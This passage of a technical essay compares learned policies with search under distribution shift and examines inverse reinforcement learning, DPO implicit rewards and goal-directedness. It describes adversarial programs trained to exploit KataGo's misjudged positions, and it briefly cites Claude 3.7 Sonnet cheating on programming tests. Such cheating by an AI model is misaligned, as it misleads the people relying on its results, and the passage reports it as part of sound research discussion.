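Distribution shift occurs when a system encounters situations unlike its training data. An amortized policy does what worked in similar training cases, so it should fail when a new situation resembles an old one but needs a different response. Search should keep working as long as its world model and evaluator remain accurate, but the evaluator's errors become harder to predict under distribution shift.

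A short derivation shows how accurate they have to be. Suppose search estimates the value of every option with an error of at most ε. Let a⋆ be the best option, â the option with the highest estimate, v the true value and v̂ the estimate. Then

v(â) ≥ v̂(â) − ε ≥ v̂(a⋆) − ε ≥ v(a⋆) − 2ε.

If the error in the value estimates is at most ε for every option that search compares, search loses at most 2ε, even in unfamiliar situations. That limit on the error must hold even for options that a sensible player would never choose.

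Training gives an amortized policy a weaker guarantee. Let g(x) be its amortization gap in situation x, p the distribution of situations in training, and q the distribution in use. If no situation is more than M times as common in use as in training, then

E_{x∼q}[g(x)] ≤ M · E_{x∼p}[g(x)].

A small average gap stays fairly small under a mild shift. If the policy is used in situations that never occur in training, this guarantee no longer applies, and only experiments can show how the policy will behave.

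### Unfamiliar chess positions

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's moves, using the ChessBench positions of Ruoss and colleagues. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions. In the removed positions, a player had more pieces of one type than they start with, or two bishops on squares of the same color. Both can happen only after a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece.

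They then tested the network on the kinds of positions they had removed, on starting positions from Chess960, and on extreme boards they built, where White has up to 15 knights and four rooks. The table shows how often the network's moves were legal and how often they matched the choices of a newer Stockfish.

| Test positions | Legal (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) | In Stockfish's top ten (%) |
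|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 96.9 |
| Ordinary game positions | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Puzzles with removed piece combinations | 99.6 | 67.7 | 92.9 |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Game positions with same-colored bishops | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| Extreme boards | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

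The network's ability to make legal moves carried over to the unusual puzzles much better than its ability to choose good ones. It made only four illegal moves in 1,000, all with a pinned piece (one that shields its own king from attack), and it handled the other 338 puzzles with pins correctly.

Agreement with Stockfish is a clear measure on puzzles, because they usually have one good move. Unfamiliar combinations of pieces lowered agreement on puzzles by less than three points. The larger drops are harder to interpret. A player with an extra queen may have many winning moves, so a move that differs from Stockfish's needn't be a mistake. The extreme boards often have dozens of legal moves, so 13.8 percent agreement with Stockfish's top ten moves may be little better than chance.

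Chess960 starting positions also have many good moves, and at most 20 legal ones. Mészáros and colleagues observe that neither Stockfish nor the network often moves a pawn one square, which leaves about 12 likely moves. A random choice among those would land in the top ten about 83 percent of the time, so the network's 88.8 percent is weak evidence that it chooses well. In 72 percent of the positions, it moved the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares, while Stockfish did so in 28 percent. The network seems to reuse a few standard openings even though the pieces behind the pawns have changed places.

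*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports a similar pattern in general language models, which play decently in positions close to their likely training data and much worse further away. The gap widens when the models reason. The paper acknowledges that the unfamiliar positions may also be tactically harder.

### New starting positions and a new goal

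Whole games give a better measure of playing strength. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, with 100 games per pairing. It scored 61 percent and finished third of six in standard chess, but scored only 36 percent and finished fifth in Chess960. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in those games, so the network's loss of strength extended beyond the opening. Stockfish can look ahead from a new position without having seen similar ones.

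On Lichess, the network was rated 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people, too, rely on memorized patterns and so lose strength in Chess960. The ratings are weak evidence because they come from different pools of players. People made up 57 percent of the network's Chess960 opponents but only 14 percent of its opponents in fast standard games.

The tests also included Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing every White piece. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because its code defines its objective as checkmate and White has no king. The tournament therefore used Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports chess variants.

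The network made legal moves 96 percent of the time in Horde but finished last, winning 15 percent of its games. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black, according to the table of results. (The accompanying text gives 76 wins as Black, which is the total for both colors.) Mészáros and colleagues interpret the better record as Black as a sign that the network had learned the value of capturing pieces. But Black also won 61 percent of the games that the Fairy-Stockfish versions played against each other, so Black may be the easier side, and the results don't show that the network adapted to the new goal.

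When the objective of the game changes, Stockfish stops working until a programmer gives it the new one, which the same kind of search can then pursue. The network has no separate objective to change, so it keeps playing moves that suited ordinary chess. Some of these happen to help in Horde, but the network would need new training to do better.

### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

Stockfish's difficulty with Horde is obvious to anyone who tries to run Stockfish on it. Errors in a learned evaluator can stay hidden for years, as they did in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo uses the AlphaZero design and is programmed with the exact rules of Go.

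In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, which doesn't require access to the network's parameters. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo.

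The adversary is weak enough that human amateurs beat it. It wins by steering the game into a type of position that KataGo badly misjudges. KataGo typically estimated its winning chance at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the decisive loss. A search can reach positions that its evaluator overrates by chance, but this opponent had trained to lead KataGo into them.

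KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08 percent at first, from positions that the attack produces. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it began to win again with a slightly different version of the strategy.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense on later networks and tried two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds, and the other used a different type of neural network. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and of *Beyond the Board* (2024), an article from the research institute FAR.AI. Search budgets are in visits, roughly the number of simulations per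 move. With about 64 visits, KataGo plays better than any human.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | None | 100 |
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97 |
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 1 million | 82 |
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 10 million | 72 |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47 |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on attack positions | 100,000 | 17.5 |
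| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | 65,536 | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024, more of the same training | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42 |
| Go program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78 |

Each defended program faced an adversary trained specifically against it, and the amount of training varied, so the rows don't form a trend over time. Some win rates come from only 40 or 50 games. Within each program, more search always lowered the adversary's win rate, but the gain was small for the added computation. The undefended KataGo needed about 2,400 times as many visits to raise its win rate from 3 to 28 percent, and at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

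Search probably helped so little because it evaluates positions with the same network that makes the mistake. Averaging the network's evaluations doesn't remove an error shared by the whole line of play. The search detects the error only when it reaches positions where the loss is obvious. With such an error, ε in the derivation above is almost the full difference between a win and a loss, so the guarantee is vacuous.

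Search can largely fix other weaknesses. An earlier adversary, trained only against KataGo without search, used a different trick to beat that version in 99.9 percent of games. When KataGo searched with just 8 visits, the adversary won only 15 percent, although it won 88 percent when it simulated KataGo's search exactly.

After nine rounds of defensive training, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to adversaries it had already faced. A new adversary then won 42 percent of games using about a quarter as much compute as the defender. Another, using less than 5 percent of the defender's compute, won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits but only 4 percent when it used 4,096. The defense therefore raised the compute needed for a successful attack, especially when KataGo searched more, but did not rule attacks out.

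KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, had learned a local rule that fails on larger structures. Tseng and colleagues built the transformer program to test this explanation. The transformer doesn't have that limitation, but it had the same weakness. The likely remaining cause is self-play, because even very long training can leave mistakes uncorrected in positions that neither side tends to create.

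This also fits the fact that other programs share the weakness. The original adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs trained by self-play, without having trained against either. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the strategy from game records and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched with 100,000 visits.

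### Planning in a learned model

KataGo at least predicts the board correctly after each move. MuZero has to learn how its environment responds, so its model may also be wrong in new conditions.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured what search adds to MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and a small version of Go. On a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the full system 100, an agent that looked only one step ahead during training and played without search afterward had a median score of 46.7. One that searched fully during training but not afterward scored 90.3. The policy network had therefore absorbed most of the benefit of search. Only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, gained much from search at test time.

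That result applies to familiar conditions. To test unfamiliar ones, they trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on mazes of a different kind. Search in the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, and beyond that scores fell sharply. When they replaced the learned model with the game's real simulator, search helped more, particularly for agents trained on few mazes. Scores still leveled off far below those of an agent trained on the test mazes, and fell at 3,125 simulations. The simulator made no errors, so the remaining errors must have come from the policy and value networks.

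Another test showed how much the search depends on the policy network. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action before looking further ahead. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so with five simulations the search could try each action once and take the one with the highest value. This did much worse than using the policy network alone. The value network had learned mostly from situations that the policy reaches, and it was unreliable after actions that the policy rarely takes, which breadth-first search also has to compare.

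MuZero's learned model has the same problem, according to He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*. They trained agents to balance a pole, land a spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout. For states that each agent reached, they listed every possible sequence of four or eight actions and measured the error

| Σ γᵏ r_k − Σ γᵏ u_k |,

where r_k is the real reward at step k, u_k is the model's prediction, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence of actions, the larger the error tended to be. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later. A deeper search in such a model can't find a better policy if the model gives that policy a low value.

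He and colleagues then removed the policy network's guidance, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising. Search in the learned model failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. In the pole task, it did much worse than search in the real simulator. The policy network normally keeps MuZero's search near actions that its model predicts well. This helps in familiar conditions, but after a shift it also steers the search toward actions that worked before.

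Better training of the model can help. *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) notes that MuZero has generalized better when combined with methods that improve its internal representation of the environment. But newer world models (learned models that predict the results of actions) are still fragile. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which introduces a platform for testing them, finds that planning success drops sharply for most models after mild changes to features such as an object's color or the background. A model's prediction error was a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed.

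One kind of error is easy to correct during use. Suppose the model predicts that action a leads to s(a) + b, where s(a) is the real outcome and b is an error common to all actions. A planner trying to reach a goal G picks the action that minimizes

‖s(a) + b − G‖ = ‖s(a) − (G − b)‖.

If a world model adds the same error b to every prediction, a planner using it plans correctly for the wrong goal, G − b instead of G. The robot can find b by taking one action and comparing the result with the prediction. In an object-pushing task, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, found that correcting b alone gave 91 percent of the benefit of AdaJEPA, a method that updates the world model as the robot acts. Errors that differ between actions are harder to fix and call for learning across many episodes.

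### What each kind needs

A policy that outputs only an action makes no prediction to check in this way. The chess network's moves look normal even when they are poor, and only a stronger player can tell. A planner's predictions can reveal its errors, but sometimes too late to help, as in KataGo's games. The table compares the systems by what they rely on.

| System | What it needs | How it fails | How visible the failure is | Whether more run-time compute helps |
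|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized policy, such as the chess network | Situations similar to training and the same objective | Repeats actions that suited other situations | Low, because its actions still look plausible | No, unless the developer adds search around it |
| Search with exact rules and a fixed objective, such as Stockfish in Horde | The same objective | Can't play, or would pursue the old objective | High if the program can't run | No, someone must change the objective |
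| Search with exact rules and a learned evaluator, such as KataGo | Accurate values for all the positions it compares | Moves confidently toward positions that the evaluator overrates | Low until the loss is close | Somewhat, at great expense |
| Search with a learned model, such as MuZero | Accurate predictions and values for all the actions it compares | Makes good plans for an inaccurate version of the world | Moderate, because one can compare predictions with results | Slightly at first, then it can do harm |

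## Reading a reward or value function out of a policy

The chess networks have no separate objective that a programmer could read or replace, but their moves still carry information about what they tend to bring about. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to use that information. It starts from a policy, usually with a description of the environment, and looks for a reward function that would make the policy a good one. Such a reward could support three different claims:

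- The reward fits the behavior. An agent that maximized it would act as the policy does in the situations already observed.
- The reward predicts behavior in new settings, where the environment or the outcomes of actions have changed.
- The network computes with the reward, which means that it represents the reward internally and uses it to choose actions.

Some reward always fits, so a good fit alone is no evidence for prediction or computation.

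### Every policy is optimal for some reward

A policy can be optimal for many different reward functions. If every action in every state earns the same reward, all policies are optimal. A reward of 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for every other action makes that policy the only optimal one. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls this problem degeneracy and deals with it by preferring the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. This gives a single reward, but that reward depends on the preference as well as on the observed behavior.

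Rewards can also differ in ways that look far less trivial. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied what happens when a designer adds a bonus to the reward to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let γ be the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. For each move from state s to state s′, add

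γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The optimal policy stays the same. To see why, let Q(s,a) be the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. Over a whole sequence of moves, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s) from the starting state. The new value is therefore

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

The value of every action available in s falls by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus can change the optimal policy in some environment.

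Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the danger with an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal and didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles. In Klassen's simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step forward makes a step forward worth 2, while a step back is still worth −1. The agent gains 1 on every round trip, so it does best by never reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in Φ, and Φ rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, a step forward is worth 2 and a step back is worth −4. A round trip then totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

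Shaping can also remove the need to plan. Suppose Φ(s) is the value of s under optimal play. After shaping, the expected immediate reward is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action, so an agent that only looks at the next reward acts the same way as a planner with the original reward. In chess against a fixed opponent, for example, a reward for winning and a reward for each improvement in the chance of winning lead to the same moves. You can't tell from a policy's moves which of these rewards it pursues, or how far ahead it looks.

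### What the probabilities add

A policy that always takes its favorite action shows only which action it ranks first. More information is available if the policy chooses actions at random, in proportion to exp(Q(s,a)/β). The constant β, called the temperature, sets how random the choice is. For two actions a and b, the normalizing sum cancels and

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)) / β.

Suppose a robot in a hallway takes the left door 73 percent of the time and the right door 27 percent. The log-odds are log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so the left door is worth about 1 more than the right if β = 1, and about 0.1 more if β = 0.1. Behavior alone doesn't determine β, because multiplying β and every reward by the same number gives the same probabilities.

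A policy of this form is optimal when the objective is the reward plus β times the entropy (randomness) of the action choices. Under this objective, a constant reward no longer explains every policy, because it would make the agent choose all actions equally often. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore argues that the constant-reward example has misled people into thinking that rewards are never identifiable.

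Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains open. They consider rewards that depend only on the state and the action. For any function v(s) whatsoever, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

The last two terms are a shaping bonus with Φ = −v. Counting the unknowns also shows that the policy doesn't fully determine the reward. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 values, but the policy gives only 300 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 values free, one for each state.

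Choosing v = 0 gives r(s,a) = β log π(a|s), which is higher for actions the policy is already more likely to take. The same construction works for every policy that gives each action nonzero probability, so it does not explain why a policy acts as it does.

### Predicting behavior in a new environment

The remaining ambiguity about the reward is harmless if the goal is to reproduce the policy in the same environment. Cao and colleagues point out that people usually want to recover a reward so they can predict what an agent will do when conditions change, and in that case the choice of reward matters.

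Suppose the door on the robot's left leads to a kitchen and the door on its right leads to an office. A reward of 1 for using the left door predicts that the robot goes left 73 percent of the time, and so does a reward of 1 for entering the kitchen. If someone swaps the rooms, the door reward still predicts 73 percent, but the kitchen reward predicts 27 percent.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) allow rewards that depend on the outcome s′ as well as the state and action. They prove that a policy of the exp(Q/β) kind then fixes the reward up to shaping and what they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. S′-redistribution also allows any reward for outcomes that never happen, such as finding the office after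 taking the left door.

A small change in the environment is enough to expose this freedom. Suppose an action succeeds half the time in training, and the learned reward is 0.5 + d for success and 0.5 − d for failure. The average is 0.5 for every d, so the training behavior can't determine d. If the action succeeds 60 percent of the time in use, its average reward becomes

0.6(0.5 + d) + 0.4(0.5 − d) = 0.5 + 0.2d,

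which can be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. Wherever the two environments' transition probabilities differ, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained in the new one.

Observing the agent in more than one environment helps identify its reward. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward can't depend on the outcome, two discount rates, or two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, are typically enough to identify it up to a constant. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose the environments, and their algorithm recovers as much of the reward as is theoretically possible in a small, logarithmic number of experiments.

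These results assume that the agent acts optimally in each environment, which an amortized policy often won't do in unfamiliar conditions. In Chess960, the network that Mészáros and colleagues studied seemed to reuse pawn moves from standard openings. An observer who assumed optimal play would conclude that the network valued those pawn moves for their own sake. The inferred reward would fit the openings but wouldn't explain how the network came to play them.

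### The implicit reward in preference training

Language models offer a case in which the reward formula is unusually simple, because a whole answer can count as a single action. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It doesn't train a separate reward model. Its starting point is the policy that maximizes

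E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, and π_ref the model before this training. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + C(x).

C(x) comes from the constraint and is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of those answers. DPO can therefore replace r with the log-ratio and adjust π directly. We can't use this log-ratio, known as the implicit reward, to compare answers to different prompts, because C(x) is unknown.

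With β = 0.1, an answer that training has made three times as likely gains 0.1 × log 3, or about 0.11, in reward. Under the usual model of preferences, people prefer one answer to another with probability 1/(1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the difference in reward. A difference of 0.11 corresponds to a preference of only 53 percent. A preference of 73 percent corresponds to a difference of 1, which requires training to change the relative odds of the two answers by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

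The formula gives a reward for any two models, regardless of how they were trained. If a developer fine-tunes a model on pirate stories, the log-ratio is a reward for which the fine-tuned model is exactly optimal. Whether the implicit reward measures anything useful is therefore an empirical question.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, tested the log-ratio as a scorer for mathematics. They wanted a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Training one normally requires a label for every step, usually obtained by generating many continuations from that step and counting how many reach the right answer. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, that takes 80 solutions per problem. They instead used only labels for whole solutions, training a model so that its log-ratio separated correct solutions from incorrect ones.

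The step scores then come without further training. After the first t tokens, let q be β times the log-ratio for those tokens alone. The average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the reference model's ways of finishing the answer equals the ratio for the part already written, because the probabilities of all continuations under π add up to 1. Therefore

q = β log E[ exp(r(y)/β) ],

with the average taken over those continuations and C(x) left out. This is a kind of value function. It lies between the ordinary average of the final reward and its maximum, and it moves toward the maximum as β shrinks. If two continuations are equally likely and have rewards of 0 and 0.1, then at β = 0.05, which Yuan and colleagues used, q is about 0.072. The score of a step is the change in q.

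The implicit scorers were trained on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, then used to pick the best of n solutions by scoring each one by its worst step. The three models that generated the solutions got 9.6, 44.6 and 63.2 percent of problems right without a scorer. Averaged over these models, the implicit scorers chose better answers than two methods that label steps automatically and six existing open reward models. Collecting step labels for one of those methods took about 39 times as much computation as training a scorer on whole solutions. Adding step labels to the implicit scorer's training did not improve the results further.

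Two other findings make it harder to interpret the log-ratio as the model's own goal. First, the models that scored answers well were not good policies, and the worst scorer was the only one that also got better at solving problems. A network can evidently hold information that ranks answers well without using it to write better ones. Second, when Yuan and colleagues built the scorer from a strong model that had already had preference training, they could drop π_ref from the score with little or no loss. Without π_ref, the score is no longer the quantity in the derivation, so its usefulness is only weak evidence that the derivation describes what the network learned.

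### Recovering a language model's training reward

Yuan and colleagues trained their models to be scorers. It is harder to work out what a developer rewarded from a finished language model. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested this with a known reward. They trained a classifier to recognize toxic comments and used it as the reward to fine-tune two small Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million parameters. They then applied inverse reinforcement learning to the tuned models' outputs, treating the models as experts.

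For each prompt, they paired a non-toxic output from the tuned model with a toxic output from the original model. They trained a linear scorer on the original model's internal representations of the texts to score the non-toxic output higher. The loss gave double weight to pairs ranked in the wrong order. The resulting rewards classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger one, slightly better than the classifier that had served as the true reward. Models fine-tuned on the recovered reward did as well as or better than the originals on toxicity tests.

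This shows that one can recover the general direction of a reward, but the test conditions were favorable. The researchers knew that the reward concerned toxicity and sorted the training pairs by toxicity, so their method resembles training an ordinary toxicity classifier. An auditor looking for an unknown objective couldn't sort the outputs this way. Also, if a recovered reward agrees with the labels better than the true reward does, it isn't a faithful copy, because it lacks some of the true reward's mistakes. Those mistakes may be what an auditor most needs to see, because reinforcement learning tends to exploit them. In a simpler demonstration with sentences ending in one adjective, the recovered reward had a recall of 0.90, but its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40.

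### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

Instead of asking which reward a policy maximizes, one can ask how much any reward helps to predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base their measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They take a candidate utility function U, which plays the role of the reward, and build the family of policies π_b that choose in proportion to exp(bQ). Here b is the inverse of the temperature, so it covers every level of competence from random to perfect. The score is

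max over b of E_π [ Σ ( log π_b(a|s) − log(1/|A|) ) ],

where the sum runs over decisions and |A| is the number of available actions. The score is the improvement over a random guess when one predicts the policy's actions by assuming that it pursues U.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The best policy in the family also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average log-probability of its predictions is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes for the cheese and a mouse that always runs away from it both score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Rescaling the utility or adding a constant doesn't change the score, and a policy that can't affect the utility scores zero.

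If the utility is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, its score fell toward zero. They then widened the goal from one square to four, using an optimal policy at each width. The score for the true reward fell, because many policies now did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for that reward. The score with an unknown utility stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicted its behavior better than the true reward did.

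The score also depends heavily on which variables the candidate utility function uses. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, because a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does always fits. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would reveal little. The utility function has to be defined over outcomes in the world, and a poor choice of outcomes can make a goal-directed system look aimless. The measure also requires running many policies in the environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

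The score depends only on the situations the policy actually meets, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment and seeing which utility function still predicts the behavior might distinguish real goals from accidental ones. This would be evidence that a reward predicts behavior in new settings, which a fit to the original data cannot provide. Kenton and colleagues used similar interventions in 2023 to define agents, but their method gives only a yes-or-no answer.

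### Recovering the environment from the policy

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy, assuming that we know how the environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study the reverse problem in *General agents contain world models*, inferring how the environment works from the policy of an agent whose goal is known. They prove that if an agent takes goals as input and is competent at enough of them, anyone who can query it can estimate the probability of every outcome of every action without looking inside the network.

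One algorithm offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes its action. For example, one goal might be that a door opens at least k times in n attempts, and the other that it opens fewer than k times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the value of k at which its choice switches gives a rough estimate of how often the door opens.

The theorem requires the environment to have finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other and must observe the state fully. Its policy must be deterministic, and for every goal that combines up to n subgoals in sequence, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is a true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate, then

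|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 at n = 101 and 0.0075 at n = 10,001. For a rare transition with P = 0.01, the bound at n = 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent needn't have learned about rare events. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, even a perfect policy puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities, so the agent needn't have learned them.

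In a test on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to stochastic agents that can't observe the full state, and requires less general competence.

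Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents must learn a world model. Their theorem doesn't cover a policy trained for one fixed goal, such as the chess networks, because it depends on comparing the agent's behavior across many goals. A language model that follows varied instructions is closer to the kind of agent it describes. Even for such an agent, the theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a world model but, as Richens and colleagues note, not that the agent uses it to plan. A giant lookup table that stored a good action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and one could extract an accurate world model from it, although the table never predicts anything.

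Similarly, a reward that predicts a policy's behavior may not be one that the network computes with. AlphaZero's search program reads the value estimates directly, so we know that the system uses them. To show that a network without search uses a reward, one would have to find the internal quantity that represents it, change that quantity, and check that the network's choices change as they would if it were planning for the new reward. Bush and colleagues did this for the plans in a Sokoban network, but not for a reward.

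## Whether a distilled policy keeps the search's objective

A lookup table can choose the same actions as a planner in every situation the table covers. But if the outcome the planner was optimizing for loses its value, the planner chooses different actions, while the table repeats its old ones until someone updates it. A network trained on the results of search could behave like either one.

### Why the objective might drop out

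The distillation loss compares the network's choices with the search's, so it doesn't include the objective. The network doesn't receive the objective as an input either.

Alex Turner makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning, where the reward does appear in the training rule. The simplest such rule changes the parameters by

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(a|s),

where α is the step size, r the reward and b a baseline such as the average reward. Suppose a policy presses a lever with probability 1/(1 + e^−z), with z = 0, α = 1 and b = 0. A press that earns a reward of 1 raises z by 0.5 and the probability from 50 to 62 percent. A reward of 2 would raise it to 73 percent. The reward sets the size of the change, and no step in the finished policy consults it.

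In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner concludes that a trained agent probably won't care mainly about reward. In his example, a trainer presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a can, which strengthens whatever computations led the AI to do so. If the AI later works out what the button does, it has a reason to avoid pressing it itself, because that would turn it into an agent that no longer collects trash. Turner's claim is narrow because he calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward, which excludes an agent that seeks clean floors.

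Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not make them pursue reward, just as evolution selected people for genetic fitness without making them pursue it. A policy can also earn high reward by pursuing something that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, a policy that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks the goal. Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the best policy for its reward, but they assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

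Turner acknowledges that the argument concerns only policies trained by trial and error without a planner, and that he had not analyzed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. He also concedes that training on many unrelated tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because the tasks have reward in common. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the post favorably, later added that reward-seeking behavior is very likely in some form, and cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on programming tests.

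The argument also doesn't cover a system that still searches, because reward is the target for explicit optimizers, as Millidge notes. If AlphaZero's search ran long enough to reach the end of every line of play, actual wins and losses would replace the network's estimates. Without the search, only the network's learned estimates and move probabilities remain.

### Why a network might keep it

A distilled policy might instead keep the search's objective because doing so can take less storage. Suppose a maze has 100 squares with four exits each, and the search finds routes to a different destination each time. Storing the best move for every pair of position and destination takes 10,000 entries. A map of where each exit leads takes 400, plus one entry for the current destination. A network with limited capacity could therefore match the search using the least storage by learning the map and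 representing the current destination as its goal.

With a single destination, the comparison reverses, because the stored moves take 100 entries and the map still takes 400. The map is smaller only with five or more destinations. Using the map also takes computation at every move, possibly more than a fixed-length forward pass allows. Real networks don't store tables and can exploit regularities such as "move toward the destination", so the numbers only illustrate the tradeoff.

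The chess networks are in the single-destination case, since checkmate is the goal of every game they trained on. Training should push them to represent threats and likely replies, and the signs of look-ahead in Leela's network fit that, but it puts little pressure on them to represent winning as one possible goal among others.

### The devaluation test

Psychologists have a way to tell stored behavior from the pursuit of an outcome. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe the standard experiment:

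1. Researchers train hungry rats to press a lever and then enter a compartment to collect a food pellet.
2. They lower the value of the pellets, either by feeding the rats beforehand or by pairing the pellets with illness.
3. They let the rats press the lever again but deliver no food, so the rats can't learn anything new about what pressing brings.

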